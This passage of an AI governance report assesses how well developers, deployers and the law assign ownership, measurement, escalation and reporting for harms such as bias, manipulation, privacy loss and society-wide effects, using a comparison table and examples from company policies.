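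Some companies already have parts of such a system. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft's frontier policy allows the release of low- and medium-risk models on the condition that they meet the requirements of its Responsible AI Program. They also report that NVIDIA, whose policy covers discrimination, scores models from 1 to 5 for risk and escalates those that score 5 to an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, which must approve them.

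The table applies the five conditions to current practice across developers, deployers and the law. Its entries are judgments, and individual companies may do better or worse.

| Harm | Named owner | Suitable measure | Power to act | Escalation | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on context | Yes, if an institution deploys the model | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract | Rare |
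| Bias | Partly | Yes | Mostly after the harm | Rare | Patchy |
| Manipulation and dependence | Clearest for children | Partly | Growing | Partly | Growing |
| Loss of privacy | Partly | Partly | Weak for linking | Unclear | Poor |
| Effects across society | No | Partly | No | No | Fragmentary |

Leaving out harms that depend on context comes closest to being defensible when an institution chooses how the model is used, as when a hospital uses one to summarize discharge letters. The hospital still needs a way to report faults to the developer, because other hospitals may be using the same model. When people use a general assistant directly, the developer is often the only organization that could manage these harms.

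For bias, measurement is the easiest condition to meet because researchers can use paired audits. But no general rule requires employers to publish audit results, and Reuel and colleagues found nothing on bias in two-thirds of developers' release reports. A developer could partly address this by publishing the largest difference between groups it will accept and naming a team with the power to delay a release that exceeds it.

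Protection against manipulation has improved most since 2025. California's laws give operators of companion chatbots specific duties toward children, and OpenAI has promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. Adults have less protection, since OpenAI routinely tests for emotional reliance but still hasn't published a score that would stop a release.

Responsibility for privacy is clearer when a company leaks data than when a stranger uses a model to identify someone. A regulator can investigate the company, but the victim and the developer might not notice the identification at all. This harm also has the strongest need for escalation, because unmasking dissidents could count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. A privacy team that found such a case should be able to take it directly to the people who run the Preparedness Framework.

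Effects that build up across society fail most of the conditions, because no single lender or chatbot company can see the whole pattern. Developers cannot reasonably take sole responsibility for these harms, but they hold much of the evidence and could at least give regulators and researchers regular access to it. A public body in each sector would then need the authority to combine records from several companies and to require changes when a pattern appeared.
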